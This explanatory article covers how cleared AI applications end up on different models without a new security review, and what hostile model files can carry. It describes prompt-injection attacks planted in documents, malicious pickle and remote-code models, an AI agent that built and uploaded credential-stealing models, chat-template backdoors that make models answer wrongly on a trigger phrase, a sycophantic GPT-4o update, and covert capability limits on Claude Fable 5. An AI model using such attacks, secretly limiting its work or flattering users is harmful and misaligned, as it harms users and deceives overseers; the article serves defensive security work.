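# Model drift after approval: replacing a cleared AI model without a new security review

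## What a security review clears, and what counts as a different model

Drift after approval occurs when an AI application runs on a different model from the one its security review cleared. In large organisations, a security team commonly examines an in-house application, asks for changes and approves it before anyone may use it. The department that owns the application, known as the business unit, then runs it for months or years. Better and cheaper models come out in that time, and eventually someone switches the application to one of them. This is a model swap, whether the replacement is a different model, a later version of the same one or an altered copy. The application keeps its name, screens and approval, but how far the approval still holds depends on what the security team originally examined.

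In a hypothetical example, an insurer's claims department uses an AI assistant that summarises claim documents and can issue small refunds. The security team cleared the assistant with model A, which the insurer downloaded from the model's developer and runs on its own servers. A few months later, the department switches the assistant to model B by changing one line of settings, and nobody repeats the review. Model B is a copy of model A that a stranger compressed and posted on a public site, and it does much the same work on cheaper hardware.

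### What an AI application consists of

Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security* describes an arrangement for its cloud customers in which the model is one part of the application, though people often call the whole application "the model." The application passes a user's input through a trained model, often adds information from databases or the web, and may call outside tools to complete a task.

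The model itself is its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A typical language model has billions of them. According to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, what a model has learned is spread across all these numbers, so there is no particular place to look for a particular piece of knowledge. This matters for security because nobody can read weights line by line as a programmer reads code, so much of a review consists of trying the model out.

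A model's weights come with several smaller files. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the weights operate on. A settings file records the model's dimensions and its defaults, such as how much randomness goes into its answers. The chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the single run of text the model reads. Each of these files is a model artefact. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security checklists, includes adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) and the separate safety models that monitor the main one in its list of model artefacts. The list appears in *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. Some model artefacts can contain code as well as data.

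The team that builds the application supplies the rest. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's words. It connects tools, which for the insurer means the service that pays refunds. It chooses a runtime, the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. It also adds guardrails, which are filters or rules that limit what the model accepts, says or does. The Coalition for Secure AI describes filters that classify incoming prompts, strip out personal data and check answers for harmful content. Each filter has its own dependencies and update schedule, so a guardrail can change after approval, just as a model can.

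Guardrails exist largely because of prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or message that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a claimant could hide an instruction in an invoice for the insurer's assistant to pay the claim. The attack is possible because the system prompt, the employee's question and the invoice all reach the model as text, and the model cannot always distinguish instructions from material to summarise.

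An organisation can use a model hosted by a supplier or run one on machines it controls. With a hosted model, the application sends text, including the organisation's documents, to the supplier's machines and receives text back. The organisation never holds the weights, so it cannot inspect them. To run a model itself, the organisation downloads the files, usually from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where developers and volunteers post models. Its documents then stay on its own machines, but it is exposed to anything harmful in the files. A downloaded model stays the same until someone replaces the files, whereas a supplier can change a hosted model overnight and keep the same name.

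### What a typical review checks

Reviews vary a lot in depth. The approval process Microsoft recommends is a fair example of a thorough one: a central record of where each model came from, an integrity check and a scan of the files, tests with hostile inputs, a security team that reads the results, and a business owner who signs off. The insurer's review of model A would have gone roughly as follows.

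The reviewer first asks who made the model and on what terms the insurer may use it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, includes a risk assessment and due diligence for any external component. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on a voluntary template for recording this information. It lists the minimum elements of an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of what a system contains. For each model, these include its producer, version, licence, lineage (which earlier model it derives from) and hash.

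A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The reviewer compares the hash of the downloaded file with the hash its developer published. A match shows that the insurer has the file the developer released, but not that the file is safe, so the team also scans it for hidden code.

The reviewer also checks data flows. Claim documents contain medical and financial details, so the reviewer wants to know where that text goes, who can read it and in which country it ends up. On the last point, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which cyber agencies from eight countries issued together in March 2026, advises organisations to watch for data that a system may send to or store in a foreign location. A related check covers permissions. ETSI's rule limits an AI system's access to other systems to what its function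 needs, so the assistant may call the refund service up to a cap but may not, for example, edit a policy.

Finally, the testers attack the assistant. They plant instructions in sample invoices, try to extract other customers' details, and check whether it declines the requests it should. ETSI tells organisations to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, instead of trusting the publisher's scores.

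### The approved configuration

Security approval applies to the approved configuration, which is the exact combination of model, files, prompts, tools, filters and runtime that was tested.

Formal certification of ordinary software has long been tied to specific versions. Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. *What happens when a certified product changes?*, from the scheme's users' forum (CCUF), gives the example of a product that goes from v1.0 to v1.0.1, where the certificate no longer applies to the new version. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2012) counts even the same basic version as a changed product if it moves to a new hardware or software platform. A changed product can keep its certificate through the scheme's maintenance process. An in-house approval is looser than a certificate and may name only the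 application. But the joint guidance from NCSC New Zealand applies the same logic to AI. It recommends that an organisation keep a registry of the specific model versions it has verified, tested and approved, and test each new version before use.

A minor update, such as v1.0 to v1.0.1, usually changes little, and a new model may do the same job as the old one. But there is decent evidence that results for behaviour under attack do not carry over from one model to another. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested DeepSeek-chat and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the same 30 malicious and 20 harmless tasks. DeepSeek complied with planted instructions at a rate of 0.492, and Llama at 0.328. A structural defence, which works outside the model, let no attack through on either, although compliance was still 0.317 with that defence in place. The outside defence therefore held when the model changed, while the model's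 own resistance varied. With only 30 attacks, however, the defence's real failure rate could still be several per cent.

Attacks also transfer unevenly between models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports tests on models that operate a web browser. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, worked on the others only 39.1% of the time. Attacks that failed during the review may therefore start to succeed after a move to a weaker model.

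The business unit also can't settle the matter by looking up which model scores better. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with identical hostile text, placed either in a tool's output or in its description. The robustness ranking reversed for 44.9% of model pairs when the text came in by the other route. Which of two models is more robust may therefore depend on how an application feeds text to them.

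The cautious rule is to count a model as different if its files have changed at all, which a hash will reveal. This rule flags some harmless changes, since converting the same weights to another file format changes the hash but can leave the behaviour exactly as it was. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that tampering with a few weights may have little noticeable effect until, past some threshold, behaviour shifts dramatically. Compressed copies like model B are harder to classify because they have the same ancestry as the original and often nearly the same name, but different weights. OWASP's chapter, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, calls for re-testing such a copy with the same safety suite as the original and filing the results under the copy's own version or hash.

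### Which findings survive a swap

Part of a security review remains valid after the model is replaced. Shayimamba Conco, who works for the security vendor Check Point, suggests asking whether the same users would remain authorised, the same data rules would apply and the security team would keep the same evidence if the application changed model providers tomorrow. Check Point sells products for this problem, but the question is still useful. It can be harder to answer than it looks, because access rules, logging and human approval sometimes depend on settings that the old model's platform supplied.

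| Finding from the review | After a model swap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network rules | Survives | The network enforces them whichever model runs. A move to a hosted model needs a new connection, and so a new rule. |
| User access | Survives | The login system decides who gets in, unless it belonged to the old model's platform. |
| Limits on tools, such as a refund cap | Depends | Survives if the payment system enforces the cap. Lapses if only the system prompt states it. |
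| Logging | Depends | Survives if the application writes the logs. May lapse if the old platform wrote them. |
| Data location | Sometimes lapses | Holds if the new model runs on the same servers. A hosted model sends the text elsewhere. |
| Supplier and licence | Sometimes lapses | A new publisher needs a new check, and a copy may come with different terms. |
| File scan and hash check | Lapses | They concerned other files. |
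| Prompt injection tests | Lapses | Resistance differs from model to model, as *The Same Zero* found. |
| Refusal behaviour | Lapses | It comes mostly from the weights and from how they respond to the system prompt. |
| Guardrail tests | Partly lapses | The filters are still there, but the testers measured them together with the old model. |

For the insurer, the data location finding still holds because model B runs on the same servers. The results of the file scan, injection tests and refusal tests no longer apply, and someone needs to read model B's licence. The refund cap needs the closest look. If the payment system enforces it, an invoice with a hidden instruction can extract only one small refund at a time. If the cap is only a sentence in the system prompt, nothing enforced it even under the old model. Model A had been observed to obey that sentence most of the time, and nobody has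 checked whether model B does.

### Three uses of the word "drift"

"Drift" has several meanings in this field, and they call for different remedies.

In machine learning, "drift" most often refers to changing input data. Suppose a storm brings the insurer thousands of flood claims of a kind that model A rarely handled well. The summaries get worse even though the weights are the ones the security team cleared. ETSI lists this "data drift" among the reasons to analyse logs for unexpected behaviour over time. The approved configuration has not changed, and the usual response is monitoring.

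Model drift can also occur when a supplier alters a hosted model. *Foundation Model Versioning*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, explains that the supplier may retrain the model, edit its own hidden system prompt, or change the hardware, the tokenizer or the default settings, possibly without telling customers. FINOS elsewhere lists this problem as *Model Version Drift* and proposes pinning, which means fixing an application to one exact model version instead of a name that can later refer to a different one. Every file and setting under the customer's control looks just as it did on the day of the approval. The effect on the review is still the same as that of a swap, because the tests were run on a model that no longer answers the requests.

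The main subject is the deliberate swap, where someone inside the organisation chooses and installs a new model. This is easier to trace than a silent supplier update because one of the organisation's own people made the change and its own systems can keep a record of it. At the insurer, that record is a single edited line in a settings file.

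## How a model gets replaced without triggering a review

### An edited setting

The claims department could change models by editing one line because most applications keep the model's name in a settings file, along with settings such as the time allowed for a reply. A developer types in the new name, restarts the application and checks that a few summaries still make sense. Many teams keep their settings in version control, which records the author and date of every edit, so anyone who looks can find when model B replaced model A. But the edit resembles hundreds of others, and the colleague who reviews it mostly checks whether the application still works. The security team doesn't hear about the change unless someone has written a rule that sends model changes to them.

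Suppliers' advice encourages developers to see the change this way. In the Google developer forum thread *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, Marián, who was worried about a model's retirement, received the reply "You simply need to update the model name string in your code." Google Cloud advises customers in a hurry to point the application to the recommended model, test its critical features, and deploy the update "like you normally would." OpenAI recommends comparing the two models' outputs, speed and cost on typical requests. This advice is sensible, but a developer could follow all of it without repeating any prompt injection tests.

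Replacing a model can also require changing other settings. Many applications set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, recent Claude models reject any request that sets a temperature other than the default. A developer who moves an application from an older Claude model may therefore have to delete that setting too, which changes a second part of the approved configuration.

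### A name whose meaning changes

Some model names are designed to be reassigned to newer models. Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models* introduced names such as "gemini-flash-latest", which always refer to the most recent version, so that developers don't have to update their code for each release. Google promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind such a name. According to its release log, Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to a new model on 21 January 2026 and to another on 19 May.

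If the insurer's settings file contained a name like this, Google would switch the model without anyone at the insurer doing anything. The only traces would be an entry in Google's log and an email to the account holder, perhaps a developer who has since changed jobs. The insurer's version control would show no edit, and its staff would have made no decision that would lead them to request a review.

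A floating name doesn't always contain the word "latest". In Google Cloud's documentation from May 2026, "gemini-2.0-flash" updates automatically, while "gemini-2.0-flash-001" is the fixed version behind it. A developer who chose the shorter name could easily believe it was a specific model. Pinning a specific name protects an application only while the supplier keeps that name pointing to the same model. In March 2026, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed its name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

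### A fresh download or a promotion

An organisation that runs its own models can have the same problem with files. Suppose the insurer's server fetches model B from a model hub, by name, each time an engineer rebuilds the machine. The stranger who posted model B uploads a revised copy under the same name. At the next rebuild the server downloads the new files, and the assistant starts using them. (The name may even have passed to a different owner, a problem that belongs with proving which model is running.)

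The stranger updated a posting and the engineer did routine maintenance, so neither would think they had replaced a model. The hub usually keeps a history of uploads, and the server may have a log of the download, but the settings file is the same as before. To find the change, someone would have to compare the new files' hashes with those in the review.

Organisations with their own data science teams often keep a model registry, and their applications load whichever version carries a label such as "production". A data scientist trains or selects a better model, runs accuracy tests and moves the label, and the application loads the new version when it next restarts. This route usually leaves the best record of any route, showing the version, who moved the label, when they moved it and the test results.

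Promoting a model looks like approving it, because someone has run tests and signed off, and the registry shows a green tick. But the tests probably measured how well the model summarises claims, and the person who signed off was probably a data scientist. NCSC New Zealand advises keeping a registry of approved versions, which works only if a version must also pass the security tests to be labelled approved.

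### A gateway in between

Large organisations often send all their model requests through a gateway, a central service that controls spending and access. The gateway can also select which model answers each request. A platform team might configure it to send easy requests to a cheap model, or to use a second supplier when the first is down. The gateway's logs should record which model answered, but the business unit may never see them. The unit has not changed its application, so it has nothing to submit for review.

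Outside companies also run gateways. APIYI, a reseller, told customers in *Nano Banana Pro / 2 redirected to the GA versions* (2026) that from 20 June it would answer requests for two of Google's preview image models with the finished versions. Customers could keep using the old names, with "zero code changes". APIYI described the quality as identical, but customers would have had to test that themselves.

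Customers sometimes notice a switch, or think they do. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, James complained to Vercel, a web hosting company that also sells access to models, that the model it sold as Gemini 3 Pro looked more like Gemini 3.1 Pro. James had only personal benchmark results and accepted that they might be wrong. But few business units test their model often enough to become suspicious.

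Fallbacks deserve particular attention because there are good reasons to have one, including that a model can become unavailable. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and forced the company to disable both models for every customer. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, also reported the suspension. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

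Applications that depended on Fable 5 either stopped working that evening or moved to another model. If an application had a fallback, the gateway could switch to it within seconds, even if the security team had never tested it. Otherwise, someone had to choose a replacement over the weekend, and few people in that position would have waited for a review. Reviewing the fallback along with the main model avoids both problems, but the reviewer has to know that the fallback exists.

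### One name, several models

Suppliers also route requests internally, so even a fixed name can cover more than one model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for attempts to copy the model's abilities and for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user receives a message. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that customers can have the request refused instead.

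Anthropic put the rate at under 5% of sessions on average, but an average over all customers is of limited use to any one of them. Anthropic routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a drug company might get a large share of its answers from that model, and an insurer that handles medical claims might get more than it expected. A reviewer who tested Fable 5 with ordinary invoices could have approved the application without testing the model behind some of its answers.

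The added risk in this case is probably small. In its own assessment, Anthropic found similarly low levels of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Opus 4.8 and in the model underlying Fable 5. Resistance to prompt injection is a separate property, though, and a reviewer would want test results for it on both models.

The routing also changed after launch. The reported way around Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the government's order, so Anthropic trained a new classifier to block that method before restoring access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. From July, a larger share of some customers' requests would therefore have gone to Opus 4.8, even though the product name stayed the same. A review completed on 10 June would have measured a different mix of the two models.

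Users could at least see those handovers. Another of Fable 5's original safeguards made the model less useful for developing advanced AI, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed this policy within days of launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its apology and its promise to make the limits visible. The direct effect was narrow because few business units build advanced AI. But Anthropic described the policy only in the model's lengthy technical documentation, and customers who had not read it would have seen no sign of the limits in the model's answers.

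### When the supplier alters a model

Suppliers also update models that customers already depend on. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a study of these updates by The Future Society, a civil society organisation. The group analysed 143 changelogs (published lists of changes) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and compared each with the sources of "systemic risk", or large-scale harm, in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice.

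According to the analysis, 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on safety and security. Compared with their first releases, updated models' accuracy rose by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning.

The 61.1% figure counts updates that could raise risk through new features, greater capability or wider availability, including the launch of an iPhone app. It does not mean that most updates made a model easier to attack. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of updates out of 143, so the analysts must have used some other base, which the article does not explain. The figures do support the conclusion that changelogs contain many changes a security reviewer might care about and few made mainly for security.

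In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users noticed that it had made the model excessively agreeable. The model even praised a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed medication. Any business using GPT-4o in its application could have received that behaviour without changing its own settings.

### When the supplier retires a model

Retirement is the most predictable way a model gets replaced, since suppliers usually publish a date. Notice periods vary widely, and so does what happens when they end.

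| Supplier | Notice | Requests after the date | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for general models, three for specialised ones and as little as two weeks for previews | Fail | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026 for 11 December |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026 for 22 January 2027 |
| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks before a "latest" name moves; varies for other names | Often go to a newer model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice on 2 November 2026 for 1 December |

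These periods have exceptions. OpenAI allows itself to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and its schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Microsoft, which hosts models for its cloud customers, sets a retirement date 18 months after launch but can bring it forward if a model has security problems. In the Google forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a forum member gave two weeks as the minimum notice for preview models, but Google's release log shows that Gemini 3 Pro Preview was shut down eleven days after the announcement.

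A failed request stops the application, so someone in the business unit has to choose a new model. This helps security because a rule could require a review at that point, although the person may still skip it, especially when users are impatient. OpenAI's and Anthropic's notice periods also leave time for a review if the right person reads the email.

Google's Gemini API, which applications use to access Gemini models, often works differently. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. By 8 October it had retired the model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The release log has no earlier entry announcing the switch, although Google may have emailed customers. A security team that started its review on release day and took a month would have had an up-to-date approval for about four weeks.

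It can be hard to plan for a model's replacement. A business unit that prepared for the successor Google recommended for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have prepared for the wrong model. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* recommended Gemini 3 Pro. On 18 September 2026, the release log described the 2.5 models as "not deprecated". Six weeks later, Google announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. Flash is a different product line, built for speed and lower cost.

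Customers could have noticed that change, because Google bills the requests at the Flash rate and warned that some older requests might stop working. The next change may be harder to spot. From 15 December 2026, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released only in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. The price per unit of text and the format of requests are the same, so "existing integrations keep working". Google advises customers to check their time limits, output length cap and setting for how much the model reasons, because Carbon may reason for longer.

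The rules can also differ for the same model bought from different sellers. On Google Cloud, requests for a retired Gemini model typically fail instead of moving to a successor. Amazon's and Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for Claude models, and Anthropic tells customers of any cloud platform to check the dates instead of relying on an email. The security team therefore needs to know which model the business unit uses and where it buys it.

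### Why nobody asks for a review

Most of these routes involve several people who are doing their jobs properly. The explanations below are inferred from how the tools, notices and prices work, not from surveys.

A company's list of approved software typically has a row for each application. The insurer's would show "claims assistant", its owner and the date of approval, but not the model. Replacing the model changes nothing on the list, so an annual check of the list won't reveal the replacement. For hosted models, the missing information is fairly easy to get. Anthropic, for example, lets customers download their usage broken down by model and by API key, the credential an application uses to identify itself. Someone still has to match the keys to applications and compare the result with what the security team approved. An organisation that runs its own models can't get this information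 from a supplier.

Another difficulty is that ownership is split. At a large insurer, the claims department may own the application, a data team the model registry, a platform team the gateway, and the purchasing office the supplier's account. The security team examines the whole arrangement once, at approval. After that, each group sees only the changes in its own part, and a notice that the model is being retired may go to the group least able to judge what it means, such as the purchasing office, which could reasonably file it as a billing matter.

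Lower running costs give the business unit a strong reason to switch models. Suppose a new model costs a tenth as much to run as the current one, but passes 70% of the tasks on a coding test where the current one passes 90%. A team that writes difficult software might not accept the drop, but a department that summarises invoices might hardly notice it, and coding scores are a poor guide to that work. Neither the cost nor the coding score measures how the model responds to an instruction hidden in an invoice.

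A model's price can also rise when the model itself hasn't changed. When Gemini 4 Carbon's introductory offer ended on 30 November 2026, its price rose from $2 to $4 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). Google already offered a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at $1.50. For a manager whose bill has doubled, the obvious remedy is to switch to Hydrogen, and the saving appears in the department's budget the following month. A security review would delay that saving, while the risk it might reduce falls on the whole company.

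The business unit has a fair argument. Newer models are often better, and staying on an old one can be dangerous, which is why Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model quickly over security problems. Taking three months to review every update would leave applications on outdated models or, more likely, lead people to avoid review. But the approval covered one application, with its own tools and documents, and a model that is better in general may not be better there.

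### JPMorgan's replacement risk model

Holding a review is not always enough either, as JPMorgan's experience in 2012 shows. The bank had a formal process for reviewing the model involved, which was a set of financial formulas rather than an AI model. Two long investigations later described what went wrong: JPMorgan's own *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) and a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

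JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. It measured its trading risk with a value-at-risk model, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January 2012 the office was exceeding its risk limit. At the end of that month it switched to a new model, which roughly halved the estimate and brought the office back under the limit.

The bank's Model Review Group did review and approve the new model, under pressure from the investment office to work quickly. The reviewers did only limited back-testing (checking a model's estimates against past results). They knew that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but the office never finished doing so.

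The model in use then turned out to differ from the approved one. The software used a different method for one calculation, with only a minor effect. A more serious error was in a spreadsheet formula that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which the model's designer had intended. This made the market look about half as volatile as it was and lowered the risk estimate. The bank went back to the old model in May 2012, and the trades eventually lost more than $6 billion.

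The faulty estimate was only one cause of the loss. The traders had also built up enormous positions, and managers had ignored other warnings. But the Model Review Group had approved a method, not the collection of spreadsheets the investment office ran. The equivalent mistake for an AI application would be to approve a model by name and never check which files and settings the business unit installed.

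## What a model file can carry besides weights

When the claims department switched to model B, the insurer's server downloaded files that a stranger had put together. Bad weights can make a model give bad answers, but they can't start a program on the server by themselves, because a runtime only does arithmetic with them. Depending on the format, the download may also include code that the server runs and instructions that the model follows, and the person who posts the model chooses both.

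### What happens when an application loads a model

A runtime usually starts with the settings file, which identifies the type of model and the code needed to run it. It loads the weights and the tokenizer, then applies the chat template to each user message and passes the resulting text to the model.

Hostile content in a model file can take effect at different stages. Code that runs during loading takes effect before anyone can test the model's answers. An altered chat template takes effect during conversations, possibly only a few of them. A file can also contain data that the runtime never reads, which does nothing until another program extracts it.

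Code that runs while a model file loads has the same permissions as the application. It can read the application's environment variables, which are settings that often include credentials. The insurer's server holds the credentials for the claim documents and the refund service, so an attacker whose code runs there could copy the documents and request refunds without involving the model. Only a refund cap in the payment system would still limit the loss.

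An altered chat template usually lets an attacker do less, because it can affect only what the model writes and which tools it calls. At the insurer, the model could write false summaries, include dangerous links or issue refunds that nobody asked for. An attacker could do much more on a developer's laptop if an AI agent there has permission to run commands.

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which Python carries out as it reads the file. These instructions can call functions, including ones that start other programs, so opening a pickle file from a stranger can run code that the stranger chose. PyTorch, a library widely used to build models, has long stored weights in this format, often in files ending in ".bin" or ".pth".

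In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files opened a "reverse shell", a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either one. Each file began with the hostile code and broke off soon afterwards. To see what a broken pickle file does, the company made one that writes a line of text to disk, then damaged it near the end. Loading the file wrote the text before producing an error. A developer who gets an error from a new model and moves on to another may therefore already have run an attacker's code.

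The two models were probably an experiment. They did not imitate any popular model, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them as posted. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of a report on 20 January and updated its scanner to handle broken pickles.

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes a more practical attack. One account had uploaded several pickle files to Hugging Face that, when loaded, downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a machine. The trojan ran on Linux, which is common on servers, and its maker had built it with VShell, a tool for security testers that suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have also used. Rapid7 names no victims. A careful person might have noticed the problem, because Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files, and the three whose sizes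 Rapid7 lists were between 495 and 1,583 bytes, while a real language model usually takes up gigabytes.

From version 2.6, PyTorch's standard loading function blocks most attacks of this kind by refusing, by default, pickle instructions that could run arbitrary code. This doesn't protect an application that uses an older version, turns the default off or opens pickles in some other way. An insurer that hasn't updated its runtime since approving model A should check which version it has before loading anything new.

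### Python code shipped with a model

Some models have a new design that existing libraries can't run, so their developers include Python code with the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs this code only if the application turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". This is a reasonable safeguard, but the option can stay on when the model is replaced. Suppose an application's developer turned it on for model A after the security team had read model A's code. If the developer later switches to model B by changing only the model name in the application, model B's code runs without anyone having read it.

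ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack through this route, which JFrog, a software security company, reported on 24 November 2026. A new Hugging Face account had posted a model that day named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which suggests a customised version of one of Meta's small models. The files contained a credential-stealing program instead of real weights. The settings file directed Transformers to the attacker's Python code, so anyone who loaded the model with the option turned on would run the program. The attacker also put the same program in two pickle files and tried a third route through the chat template.

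The program collected environment variables and any token that gave access to the surrounding group of servers, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that blocks traffic to unknown sites might well let this through, because its servers already download models from Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting those servers download from the site but not upload to it.

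JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model, but it could not identify the person directing the agent. The agent was a copy of ARTEX, a tool that TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes as combining AI agents and reconnaissance. The article reports that researchers had found over 1,400 exposed copies. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run set off the program on its own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. JFrog learned much of what it knows about the operation from this leak.

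About five hours later, the account returned under a new name with another model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. This version searched for settings that appear to belong to a particular model-hosting platform, so the attacker may have had a target in mind. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim. Up-to-date versions of PyTorch and Transformers would have blocked the pickles and the chat template trick, but not the Python code if a user had agreed to run it.

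A flaw in the loading software can give attackers another route. In June, CSO Online (2026) reported a high-severity flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let an attacker run code through a model's settings file. A reviewer could easily overlook that file because it looks like a list of names and numbers.

### What safetensors prevents and what it leaves open

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a safer replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains a header describing each block of numbers, followed by the blocks themselves. The loader copies the blocks into memory without running any code. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file whose blocks don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't add a program at the end.

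A rule that allows only safetensors files is therefore worth having, but it covers only the weights. The settings, tokenizer, chat template and any Python code are in separate files, which don't change when a model is converted from pickle to safetensors. The second model in JFrog's case had no weights, so a rule about the format of weights would not have blocked it.

A model's weights can also hide data. "EvilModel", a 2021 paper, showed that malware can be hidden in the least significant digits of the weights, where changes have little effect on the model's answers. An attacker still needs another program to extract and run the malware. The safetensors format also doesn't prevent the weights from containing a backdoor, which is behaviour built into the model that appears only when a trigger is present.

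### Chat templates that add instructions

GGUF, the format of model B, instead puts the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template in one file, which is convenient for people who run models on their own machines. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, and that the format accounted for about 90% of the compressed models there. Developers typically release the full-size weights and volunteers convert them to GGUF, so the template in a GGUF file has often been handled by someone the developer has never met.

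A chat template is supposed to mark which text comes from the system prompt, which from the user and which from the model. It can use conditions and loops, like any program. Someone who edits the template can make it add an instruction whenever a user's message contains a certain phrase. The user can't see the added text, because the chat window shows only the conversation. The model receives it as part of its system prompt, with the same authority as the company's instructions. A guardrail that checks users' messages and documents doesn't catch it, because the text comes from the template.

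Templates have also caused more conventional security problems. In May 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, popular software for running GGUF models, that let a template run code on the machine. The maintainers fixed it by running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no access to the rest of the system. A sandbox can't stop a template from adding an instruction, though, because templates are designed to add text.

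Fogel and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Pillar Security or at Fujitsu, measured the effect on 18 models from seven families. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using a clean or a poisoned template, with or without a trigger phrase. The trigger was "please answer precisely", which a real user might well type. When the phrase appeared, the poisoned template inserted an instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers.

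| Model family | Correct answers with clean template | Correct answers with poisoned template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen | 91% | 25% |
| Mistral | 86% | 16% |
| Aya Expanse | 95% | 7% |
| Gemma | 93% | 7% |
| Phi | 89% | 20% |
| Average | 90% | 15% |

The wrong answers were easy to believe. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, the model with the clean template correctly answered the priesthood. With the poisoned template and the trigger, it answered that his father had wanted him to become a doctor. A similar error in an otherwise sensible summary of an insurance claim might be a wrong date or amount.

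A poisoned template is hard to find by testing the model. Unless the input contains the trigger phrase, the template produces exactly the same text as the clean one, so it doesn't affect the model's answers. The insurer's testers could send model B thousands of sample invoices and see nothing unusual unless they happened to include that phrase.

In another test, the poisoned template instructed models to include a link chosen by the attacker. With the trigger present, the average success rate was 90% for a visible link, 81% for one hidden in the answer's formatting and 67% for one disguised by encoding. The paper's headline figure of over 80% therefore applies only to the first two forms. No model produced the link without both the poisoned template and the trigger. Results for three of the models were similar on all four runtimes tested, so switching runtimes would not protect the insurer.

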